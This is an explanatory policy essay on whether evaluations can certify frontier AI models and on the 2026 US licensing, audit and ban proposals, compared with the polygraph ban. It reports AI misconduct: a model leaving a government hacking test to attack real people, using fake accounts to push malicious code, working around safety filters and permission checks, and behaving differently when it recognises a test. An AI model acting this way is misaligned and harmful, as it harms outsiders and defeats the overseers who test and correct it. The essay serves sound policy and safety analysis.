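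The law is stricter than the 1988 Act in that it also covers state and local governments, but it is much weaker in other respects. It protects "employees" and does not mention applicants, so it may not cover video interviews like Baker's. It allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety" without defining safety, and it exempts some work under federal defense and aviation contracts. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, compared with $26,262 under the 1988 Act.

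California's legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. An earlier version would also have banned inferences from how people walk and limited facial recognition to unlocking devices and secure areas, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that later drafts removed those limits and an explicit right for employees to sue.

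Two bills in Congress would go further. The House's *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026) covers applicants as well as employees, and would stop employers from using data to predict any emotion "unrelated to the work". That wording leaves a large gap, because a seller of interview software would say that an applicant's enthusiasm or calm is related to the work, and the bill would not require the seller to prove it.

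The companion No Robot Bosses Act takes the certification approach. Developers and employers would have to evaluate hiring software before using it and assess its effects every year, according to Biometric Update's *US senators target AI, biometric surveillance in the workplace*. Applicants could ask for a human review instead. The evaluations would cover the software's design and testing as well as discrimination, so they could be broader than New York's audits.

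## Whether tests can certify a frontier model

Lie detectors and hiring software are themselves tests, and a regulator has to decide whether employers may use them. A frontier model is the product being tested, and the doubtful test is the evaluation a certifier would use to approve or reject it. Congress could ban unreliable lie detectors, but a certifier who doubts the evaluations still has to decide what to do about the model.

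The polygraph did most of its harm through false positives, when honest people failed. In testing frontier models, false negatives are the greater danger, because a single harmful model that passes can affect everyone who uses it and many people who don't. A developer whose safe model fails loses time and money, but unlike a rejected job applicant, it can study the results and ask for another test.

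### What developers test before release

Developers often publish their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Both are the same underlying model. Fable is for the general public and blocks some requests about biology and hacking, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards.

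Capability tests measure how much harm someone could do with the model's help. Some are automated, such as virology questions and hacking tasks. In others, specialists use the model to plan an attack and then rate how much the model helped. The model could refuse a task it is able to do, so Anthropic ran many of the biology tests on a version without the usual safeguards.

Anthropic compares the results with thresholds. A model crosses the lower biology threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce a known chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher.

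Behavior tests check what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives models simulated jobs as research assistants in an AI company and checks whether they sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models tested.

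Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. Outsiders can usually test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them. AISI had tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Developers then combine the evidence into a written argument that the risk is acceptable. In a risk update for its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic (2026) described how a model with unintended goals might cause harm. It then set out its evidence, including experience with earlier models and the ways people use them.

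Outsiders sometimes review these arguments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is one such review, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. Reviewers working this way can find weak reasoning, but not errors in data they never saw.

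*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) divides the validity of such evaluations into several questions: whether a test measures the intended property, whether its setting resembles real use, and what conclusions its results justify. An evaluation can do well on one and badly on another.

### From test scores to real harm

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology exam that includes images, while human experts averaged 0.22. This is strong evidence that the model can answer difficult questions about viruses, but much weaker evidence that a person with the model could make a virus.

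*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The participants worked for eight weeks on five tasks that modeled the steps of producing a virus.

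Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

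Forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group to finish the core tasks. Exam scores and expert opinion therefore both seem to have overstated what a novice could do with AI in mid-2025. Newer models may help novices more, and trained biologists are better at spotting a model's mistakes. The trial also provided a working laboratory and supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

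A certifier could require a trial like this for every model, but the results would arrive late. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Developers released two new models during the eight-week trial.

Developers also have doubts about the quicker tests. In one, a model designs DNA fragments and an automated grader scores them. In the system card, Anthropic says it is increasingly concerned that the scores are not a meaningful guide to whether the designs would work. The grader may reject some valid designs and pass others that would fail in a laboratory.

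People judging a model can disagree as much as polygraph examiners do. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts compared Mythos 5.1's help to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third scored it 0 out of 4.

Somebody also has to decide what the scores mean. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that a team would have needed 15 working days to reproduce its work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. But no team's plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the higher biology threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have crossed it. He also doubted that these methods would catch a sudden jump in ability before it caused trouble. An official certifier would need to set the passing score in advance. Otherwise, a developer could argue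 after each test that the new result was only slightly worse than the last.

### Tests that the model recognizes

A behavior test is most informative when the model doesn't treat the situation as a test, whereas a polygraph examiner tries to convince people that the polygraph works.

Models often consider whether they are being evaluated. In a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. This was only one test, and a model that considers whether it is being evaluated may still behave as it would in real use.

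The reasoning a model writes before it answers can reveal its suspicion that it is being tested, but doesn't always, so Anthropic also looks for signs of this suspicion in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge found that awareness of a test had influenced a choice in 43 percent of the company's behavior-test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

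The best evidence comes from experiments that change a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* describes such experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. The model took more covert actions when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they added such reasoning. So in those experiments, ordinary testing would have made the model look safer than it was.

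Other studies have found smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing statements about being tested barely changed the answers of several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The size and even the direction of the effect seem to vary between models, so a certifier can't apply the same correction to every score.

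*SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robots. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 percent of the dangerous tasks where it suspected a test and in 39 percent of those where it didn't. At those rates, if the model suspected every certification test but never suspected one in real use, a certifier would miss more than a third of its unsafe behavior. But this simple comparison can mislead, because the tasks that looked most like tests may also have been the most obviously dangerous, which could explain part of the gap. In one case, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" response to a simulated test, then guessed that it was expected to pour the substance, and poured it.

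Models can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a simulated network while the model had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes.

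Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation to check whether a developer could dismiss such behavior because the model thought nobody was real. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

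Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, or the newer models could be more aware that they are being tested.

Evaluators are trying to fix this. AISI has built a tool that makes its tests look more like everyday use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models recognize a particular test, so that evaluators can improve or drop the most obvious ones. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings, so that they can weaken the signals linked to recognizing a test and see whether the model's behavior changes.

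Realistic tests can put outsiders at risk, however. AISI had connected its models to the internet because a real attacker would have a connection. After the incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most testing only after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Those precautions protect outsiders, but they may also make the tests easier for models to recognize.

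### Failures too rare to find

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure. Suppose a model passes all 10,000 of a certifier's independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 in 10,000. The certifier can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that, but a rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean about 300 failures in a million uses.

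If a model passes all n tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A certifier would therefore need about three million tests without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses.

The table shows how often models with different failure rates would pass all 10,000 tests.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 10,000 tests | Expected failures in a million uses |
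|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 |

The tests almost always catch a model that fails once in 1,000 uses. But a model that fails once in 100,000 uses passes nearly as often as one that never fails, so the certificate doesn't distinguish between them. At that rate, a million uses would produce about ten failures, which would be an excellent record if they were badly formatted spreadsheets but not if they were attacks on other people's computers.

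The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Evaluators often run the same scenario many times, and if a model passes a scenario once, it will probably pass it again. If the 10,000 tests were 100 scenarios run 100 times each, and the result depended only on the scenario, the certifier would have 100 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 3 percent, or 30,000 failures in a million uses.

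The result is even weaker if the model suspects that it is being tested. If a model suspected this in 96 percent of the tests and always behaved well when it did, only 400 of the 10,000 tests would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. With no failures in those 400, the upper bound on its failure rate when it suspects nothing is about 0.75 percent, or 7,500 failures in a million such uses. AISI's finding doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but it means a certifier would have to rule that out.

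A failure can also be rare overall but common in one situation. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models were told that a hacking exercise had no internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to the internet. To look for more cases, the company had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts with possible signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Most of those transcripts probably came from tests with no open connection, so the rate of four in 9.2 million may understate how often models overstep when they have one. When AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 a connection, the model overstepped in about one run in five.

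Evaluators can therefore learn more by searching for the situations that cause failures than by repeating ordinary tasks. If a model fails one time in five in such a situation, even 20 runs would reveal the problem about 99 percent of the time. But if a targeted search finds nothing, the certifier can't use that result to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, because nobody knows which situations the evaluators didn't think of.

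Monitoring a model in use provides far more cases than tests do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks during internal use, but in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. Even if the rate were exactly 0.01 percent, 10,000 tests would miss the behavior more than a third of the time. Monitoring also has false negatives, since it counts only the failures it detects.

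### What evaluations are good enough for

Evaluations don't have to be very accurate to justify a precaution. Suppose restricting a model does 1 unit of harm, while releasing a dangerous model without restrictions does 100. If the restrictions prevent the larger harm, they are justified whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 percent. A test that flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of harmless ones would be roughly as accurate as the polygraph in specific-incident studies. If the chance of danger was 0.5 percent before the test, a flag would raise it to about 2 percent, which is enough to justify the restrictions.

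The same test is much less useful for showing that a model is safe. If a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous before the test, a pass lowers that chance only to about 6 percent. To lower it below 1 percent while still passing 80 percent of harmless models, the test would have to catch about 97 percent of dangerous ones.

Nobody can yet show that an evaluation is that accurate, because there are too few known dangerous models to try it on. Researchers can create some by training models to have hidden goals, and then check whether a test detects those goals. They know the right answer in these experiments, as polygraph researchers do when they tell volunteers to steal something. But a flaw that researchers add on purpose may be easier or harder to detect than one that arises by accident.

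Developers already use evaluations to choose precautions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), it gave the general public a version with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. It said that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests but are triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. A user whose harmless question gets a weaker answer loses far less than an honest applicant who fails a polygraph test. The safeguards may still block important work by biologists and security researchers, so the company lets some of them apply for a less restricted version.

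Evaluations are most convincing when they show that a model can do something. If a model breaks into a test network, evaluators don't need a theory about hidden states to interpret the result. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model outperformed earlier ones, particularly in multi-step simulated attacks. Comparisons like this are fairly reliable because each model is given the same tasks. Evaluators can also prove that a safeguard is inadequate by getting past it.

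A failed attempt proves much less than a successful one. About a month after AISI's first report, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack that no model had completed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Better tools or instructions can also bring out abilities that an earlier test missed, and a model that recognizes a capability test might deliberately do badly. Anthropic's monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 doing this.

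Tests give the weakest support to the claim that a model will not cause serious harm once millions of people use it. A good test record is less reassuring because a model may detect that it is being tested, fail too rarely for tests to catch, or face situations the tests did not cover. New evidence can also change the conclusion. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behavior from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during hacking tests.

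For these reasons, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls testing before release necessary but not sufficient. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring their use and requiring periodic reauthorization. California regulates driverless cars similarly, but a model's failures may be harder to see than a crash. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

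## Proposals to license, block or ban frontier AI

No federal statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. In the summer of 2026, however, the Trump administration decided when the public could use some of the most powerful ones. Several members of Congress now want to require testing or approval by law, while other groups want to stop the most advanced AI development.

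### Federal approval without a licensing law

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI security. Much of it concerns the government's own defenses against attacks that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order also tells the National Security Agency and other agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before release.

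Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Even so, the plan nearly failed. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Trump called off a signing ceremony in May with about three hours' notice. His former AI adviser David Sacks had relayed industry fears that voluntary review would become licensing. Lawfare reports that the version Trump signed 12 days later cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

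On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. In July, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration, but its argument is plausible because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its product has good reason to agree to a "voluntary" request.

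The federal government has little legal basis to require review or licensing of frontier models. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration has no authority to make developers submit their models for review. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that a full licensing system would almost certainly need a new law, but they listed export controls among the existing powers that could do part of what licensing would. Federal review therefore depends on developers' consent, and the government can pressure them with powers that Congress created for other purposes.

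The administration finished the details of its review process in August but had still not published them in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models the process covered. Outsiders also can't judge whether the classified test is valid or whether officials treat competing companies alike.

Frazier and Rozenshtein nevertheless supported the order. They thought that without a settled process, officials would still get access to models, but by bargaining case by case, and a serious attack would then push the government into a panicked overreaction. However, the export controls came ten days after the order, so having a process on paper did not prevent improvised action.

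### The auditors due by December 31

On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

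The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some after a meeting of its AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

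The December deadline is for hiring the auditor, and no date is set for finishing an audit. The pledges remain voluntary. The auditors may also start a month before the standards exist. The standards are the companies' own internal ones, so an auditor could find that a company complied fully with rules that were too weak.

Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules on who may audit tech companies and how. It argues that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them. An auditor has an obvious business interest in such rules, but the problem is real, since a company that can choose any auditor may choose a lenient one.

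### The bills in Congress

The newsletter Transformer compared the main proposals on December 4. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three of them would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). Of these proposals, it is the closest to ordinary licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations, rather than the government, would test the models. Schiff had argued for legally required monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

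The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The three had released an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders.

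The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit the resources developers put into development or how fast they increase their models' capabilities. CAISI could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. She introduced the original in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not joined the new version. Under the original, a new Commerce Department official would license independent verifiers and receive reports of serious incidents (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

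In October, Politico published a confidential draft of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

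A fifth proposal may come from the Senate leadership. In September, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would let the government block unsafe models, let companies challenge those decisions in court, and override state AI laws.

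None of these proposals is law. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, as the polygraph bill did in 1986, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The case against each bill

The MONITOR Act's weak point is that approval before release gives officials power over a very valuable industry. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes mandatory approval, predicts that whoever is in office will eventually use this power for political ends. The Center for American Progress describes how this could happen under the present secret process: before an election, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model and exclude the Democratic National Committee. The Center would keep the power to restrict models but require public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps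 a way for Congress to overrule the president.

Those safeguards don't solve the capacity problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, six models would be under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and two if each took 30. A regulator without enough skilled staff would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined. MONITOR would also rely on evaluations to show that a model is safe, which is what they do worst.

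The SAFE draft avoids some of this because it also lets the government limit development directly. But a cap on computing power would slow medical research as well as dangerous work. A cap on the growth of capabilities needs a valid measure of capability, and a developer could choose tests on which its models improve slowly. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but think its biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If developers kept releasing six models every three months, they would release 36 before those measures applied.

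FRONTIER is less vulnerable to political misuse because it lacks binding standards. But a verifier might then have little to enforce except the developer's own safety plan, so even a careful verifier could confirm that a company had followed a bad plan.

Anthropic's draft best protects developers from officials who hold a grudge, because a judge would have to agree before the government could block a model. But the government would need convincing evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer would have most of that evidence. A test result showing a 5 percent chance that a model would be catastrophic might justify a delay, but a court could reasonably find that it did not prove an imminent risk.

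A voluntary system cannot bind an unwilling developer, as Just Security points out in its discussion of the June order. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits, with tests before both internal and public use (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)).

### Proposals to prohibit

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would end only when scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it.

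Unlike the 1988 Act, this ban would include conditions for lifting it. The main objection is that nobody knows in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. A labor inspector can recognize a polygraph, but a ban on superintelligence would need a substitute measure, such as the amount of computing power used. A low limit would forbid many harmless models, and a high one might take effect too late. Scientists could also struggle to reach a consensus on safety if nobody may build systems close enough to superintelligence for them to study. The statement's supporters can reply that developers should not build such a system to find out whether it is controllable.

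On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Public Citizen had signed the coalition's letter to the Senate two months earlier.

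The suit can proceed without Congress, but it would require a judge to rule on a whole technology under a law written for business disputes. An executive's warning is weak evidence about any particular model, and an order against five companies would not bind their competitors.

The narrowest proposals concern AI that develops its successors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a response to that statement, would only have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. California lawmakers went further on December 7, introducing bills that include a temporary moratorium on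 self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### Five differences

The table compares the three main bills with the proposed ban on superintelligence. FRONTIER's entries on scope, exemptions, internal use and evasion follow the July version.

| | MONITOR | SAFE draft | FRONTIER | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class covered | Advanced models at release | Frontier models before any use | Frontier models of developers with large AI research budgets | AI that greatly outperforms all humans |
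| Who must prove what | Developer must win approval | Developer must meet government standards | Verifiers assess; government may block dangerous models | Supporters must show scientific consensus and public support |
| Who is exempt | Makers of less advanced models | Makers of less advanced models | Smaller developers | Nobody |
| Internal use | Approval applies to release | Tests come first | Loss of control counts as a serious incident | Banned |
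| Defense against evasion | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators on site | Licensed verifiers and incident reports | None specified |

Most exemptions depend on how a proposal defines the developers it covers. The July FRONTIER Act covered only developers that invest heavily in AI research, and its supporters presented this as a way to spare startups, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Spending is easy to check but an imperfect guide to danger, because a company might build a dangerous model cheaply by copying methods that others paid to develop.

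The most important difference between polygraphs and frontier models is the risk from internal use. The 1988 Act did not need to cover what a polygraph company did in its own laboratory, because nobody lost a job over tests run there. A frontier model can cause harm before its release if it escapes from a test, helps someone steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or sabotages the company's research. Earlier in 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during a government test. A rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent such harm. It could also encourage a developer to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build the next one.

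Testing before internal use also has drawbacks. Developers constantly use unfinished versions of a model, so the law would have to specify at what point a version needs testing. If every change required a new test, ordinary debugging could stop for weeks.

Developers can evade a rule by hiding dangerous results, and a model might deceive the people testing it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counted as a serious incident if it happened outside a designed test and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That is useful, but it depends on the developer noticing and reporting the deception. SAFE's evaluators would be on site and could look for themselves, although after years inside a company they may come to see its problems as the company does.

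### Lessons from the polygraph ban

Before 1988, an employer in Maryland could get around the state's polygraph law by sending applicants to Virginia. A California moratorium on self-improving AI could fail in the same way if companies moved the work to data centers in other states. A federal rule would close that gap. The 1988 Act also stops employers from using a forbidden test result, wherever the test took place. An equivalent rule for AI would bar companies from selling or using a model developed by forbidden methods, no matter where it was developed. That rule may be harder to enforce, because a polygraph report is easy to recognize but a finished model may show no sign of how its developer made it.

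Representative Jeffords feared in 1987 that employers would mistake federal standards for approval of the polygraph. The six companies in the White House accord will soon be able to say that they have external auditors, and customers may take this as evidence that the companies' models are safe even before any auditor has finished work. A narrowly worded certificate reduces this danger. "The government tested this model's hacking ability for 30 days" is useful to a bank, whereas "approved by the government" might lead it to skip its own checks. The risk of false reassurance therefore justifies wording certificates carefully, but not doing without them.

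The 1988 Act exempted governments, and later administrations used polygraphs in some of the ways Congress had forbidden companies to use them. A similar exemption for frontier AI would be harder to defend. The safeguards that supporters of the polygraph exemption cited, such as follow-up investigations, would not stop an intelligence agency's model from attacking outside computers. The government would also have a conflict of interest, because it buys models from the companies it would regulate. The Center for American Progress notes that the Defense Department was in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. Separating the officials who buy models from those who approve them would reduce the conflict of interest, as would applying the same safety tests to models built for the government.

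Lawmakers could forbid a dangerous kind of AI development by default and permit limited versions of it, just as the 1988 Act lets employers test a suspect after a specific loss. The polygraph exemption worked best where its conditions reduced the risk of error, as the suspicion requirement did. For AI, similar conditions could include cutting the model off from the internet or limiting its computing power. Requiring developers to keep good records would help investigators after an accident but would do little to prevent one.

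A ban's effect also depends on what people use instead, as the switch to written honesty tests showed. If the government blocks an American model, some customers will use an older one, but others may choose a foreign model or one that anyone can download. A biologist may be no worse off with the replacement, but a person looking for help with an attack might end up with a model that has no safeguards. The regulator would therefore have to compare the blocked model with its likely replacements.

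### Where the comparison breaks down

Employers lost little when the US banned most workplace polygraph tests, because the tests had doubtful value and one narrow purpose. A single frontier model can write software, help design drugs and find security flaws. Banning the model would remove all of these benefits, while a ban on one use is hard to enforce because any user can ask for it in plain language. The benefits don't rule out every ban, but they make it much more important to define narrowly what a ban covers.

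The polygraph also changed slowly enough that Congress could rely in 1988 on a review from 1983, but a five-year-old review of frontier models would be too outdated to use. In a 2023 proposal for an AI licensing body, the Office of Sen. Blumenthal gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that should need a license. By late 2026 GPT-4 was far behind the frontier, and a rule requiring a license for any model at its level or above would cover many ordinary products.

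A definition that moves with the frontier, like the one the Center for American Progress uses, has the opposite problem. It would stop covering a model with Mythos's hacking ability once other models had moved well ahead, even though that model could still break into the same unpatched computers. Lawmakers could instead list dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make a biological weapon, and cover any model that has one of them, but the rule would then depend on evaluations again.

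An inspector who stops an employer's polygraph testing stops the harm, because the employer has to give a new test each time, but someone who copies a model's weights can keep using them whatever happens to the original. The export controls could take Mythos and Fable away from the public because Anthropic ran the models on computers that it controlled or rented. They could not have recalled weights that people had already downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)), which works for a model on the developer's computers but not for a stolen copy. The case for testing before release is stronger when a developer plans to publish the weights, because regulators can't correct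 a mistake later.

A polygraph ban protects the workers it covers even if every other country allows the tests. But a model developed in China could attack computers in the United States, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also working on frontier models. American rules would bind those companies only when they did business in the United States. Trump gave the race with China as his reason for postponing the June order.

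The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) advised clients that the new US rules could affect access to frontier models around the world. Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, examines what this means for countries, such as India, that rely on American models. If these countries can't count on access, they have more reason to build their own models or buy Chinese ones, and American regulators would then have less influence over the models people use.

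The last difference is how much harm one mistake can do. When a polygraph test passed a thief, one employer usually bore the loss, so a regulator could accept some errors and judge polygraph testing by its average results. One dangerous AI model could harm people everywhere, so its regulator also has to consider the chance that even one such model gets through. Suppose developers eventually submit 20 catastrophically dangerous models, and the tests catch each one with 95 percent probability. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If the tests all miss the same kind of danger, all 20 might get through.

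This calculation depends on the assumption that such models will exist, and people who doubt that have reason to weigh the benefits more heavily. Polygraph opponents could at least estimate how many honest workers failed the test. For catastrophic AI there are incidents and near misses but no comparable record, so even the size of H, the harm from a failing system, is disputed.

### One case: fully automated AI research

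In fully automated AI research, AI systems would choose what to investigate, write the code, run the experiments and train their own successors, without people deciding which steps go ahead. This could speed up progress, including safety research. It could also produce models faster than people can check them, and a flaw in one generation might carry over to the next.

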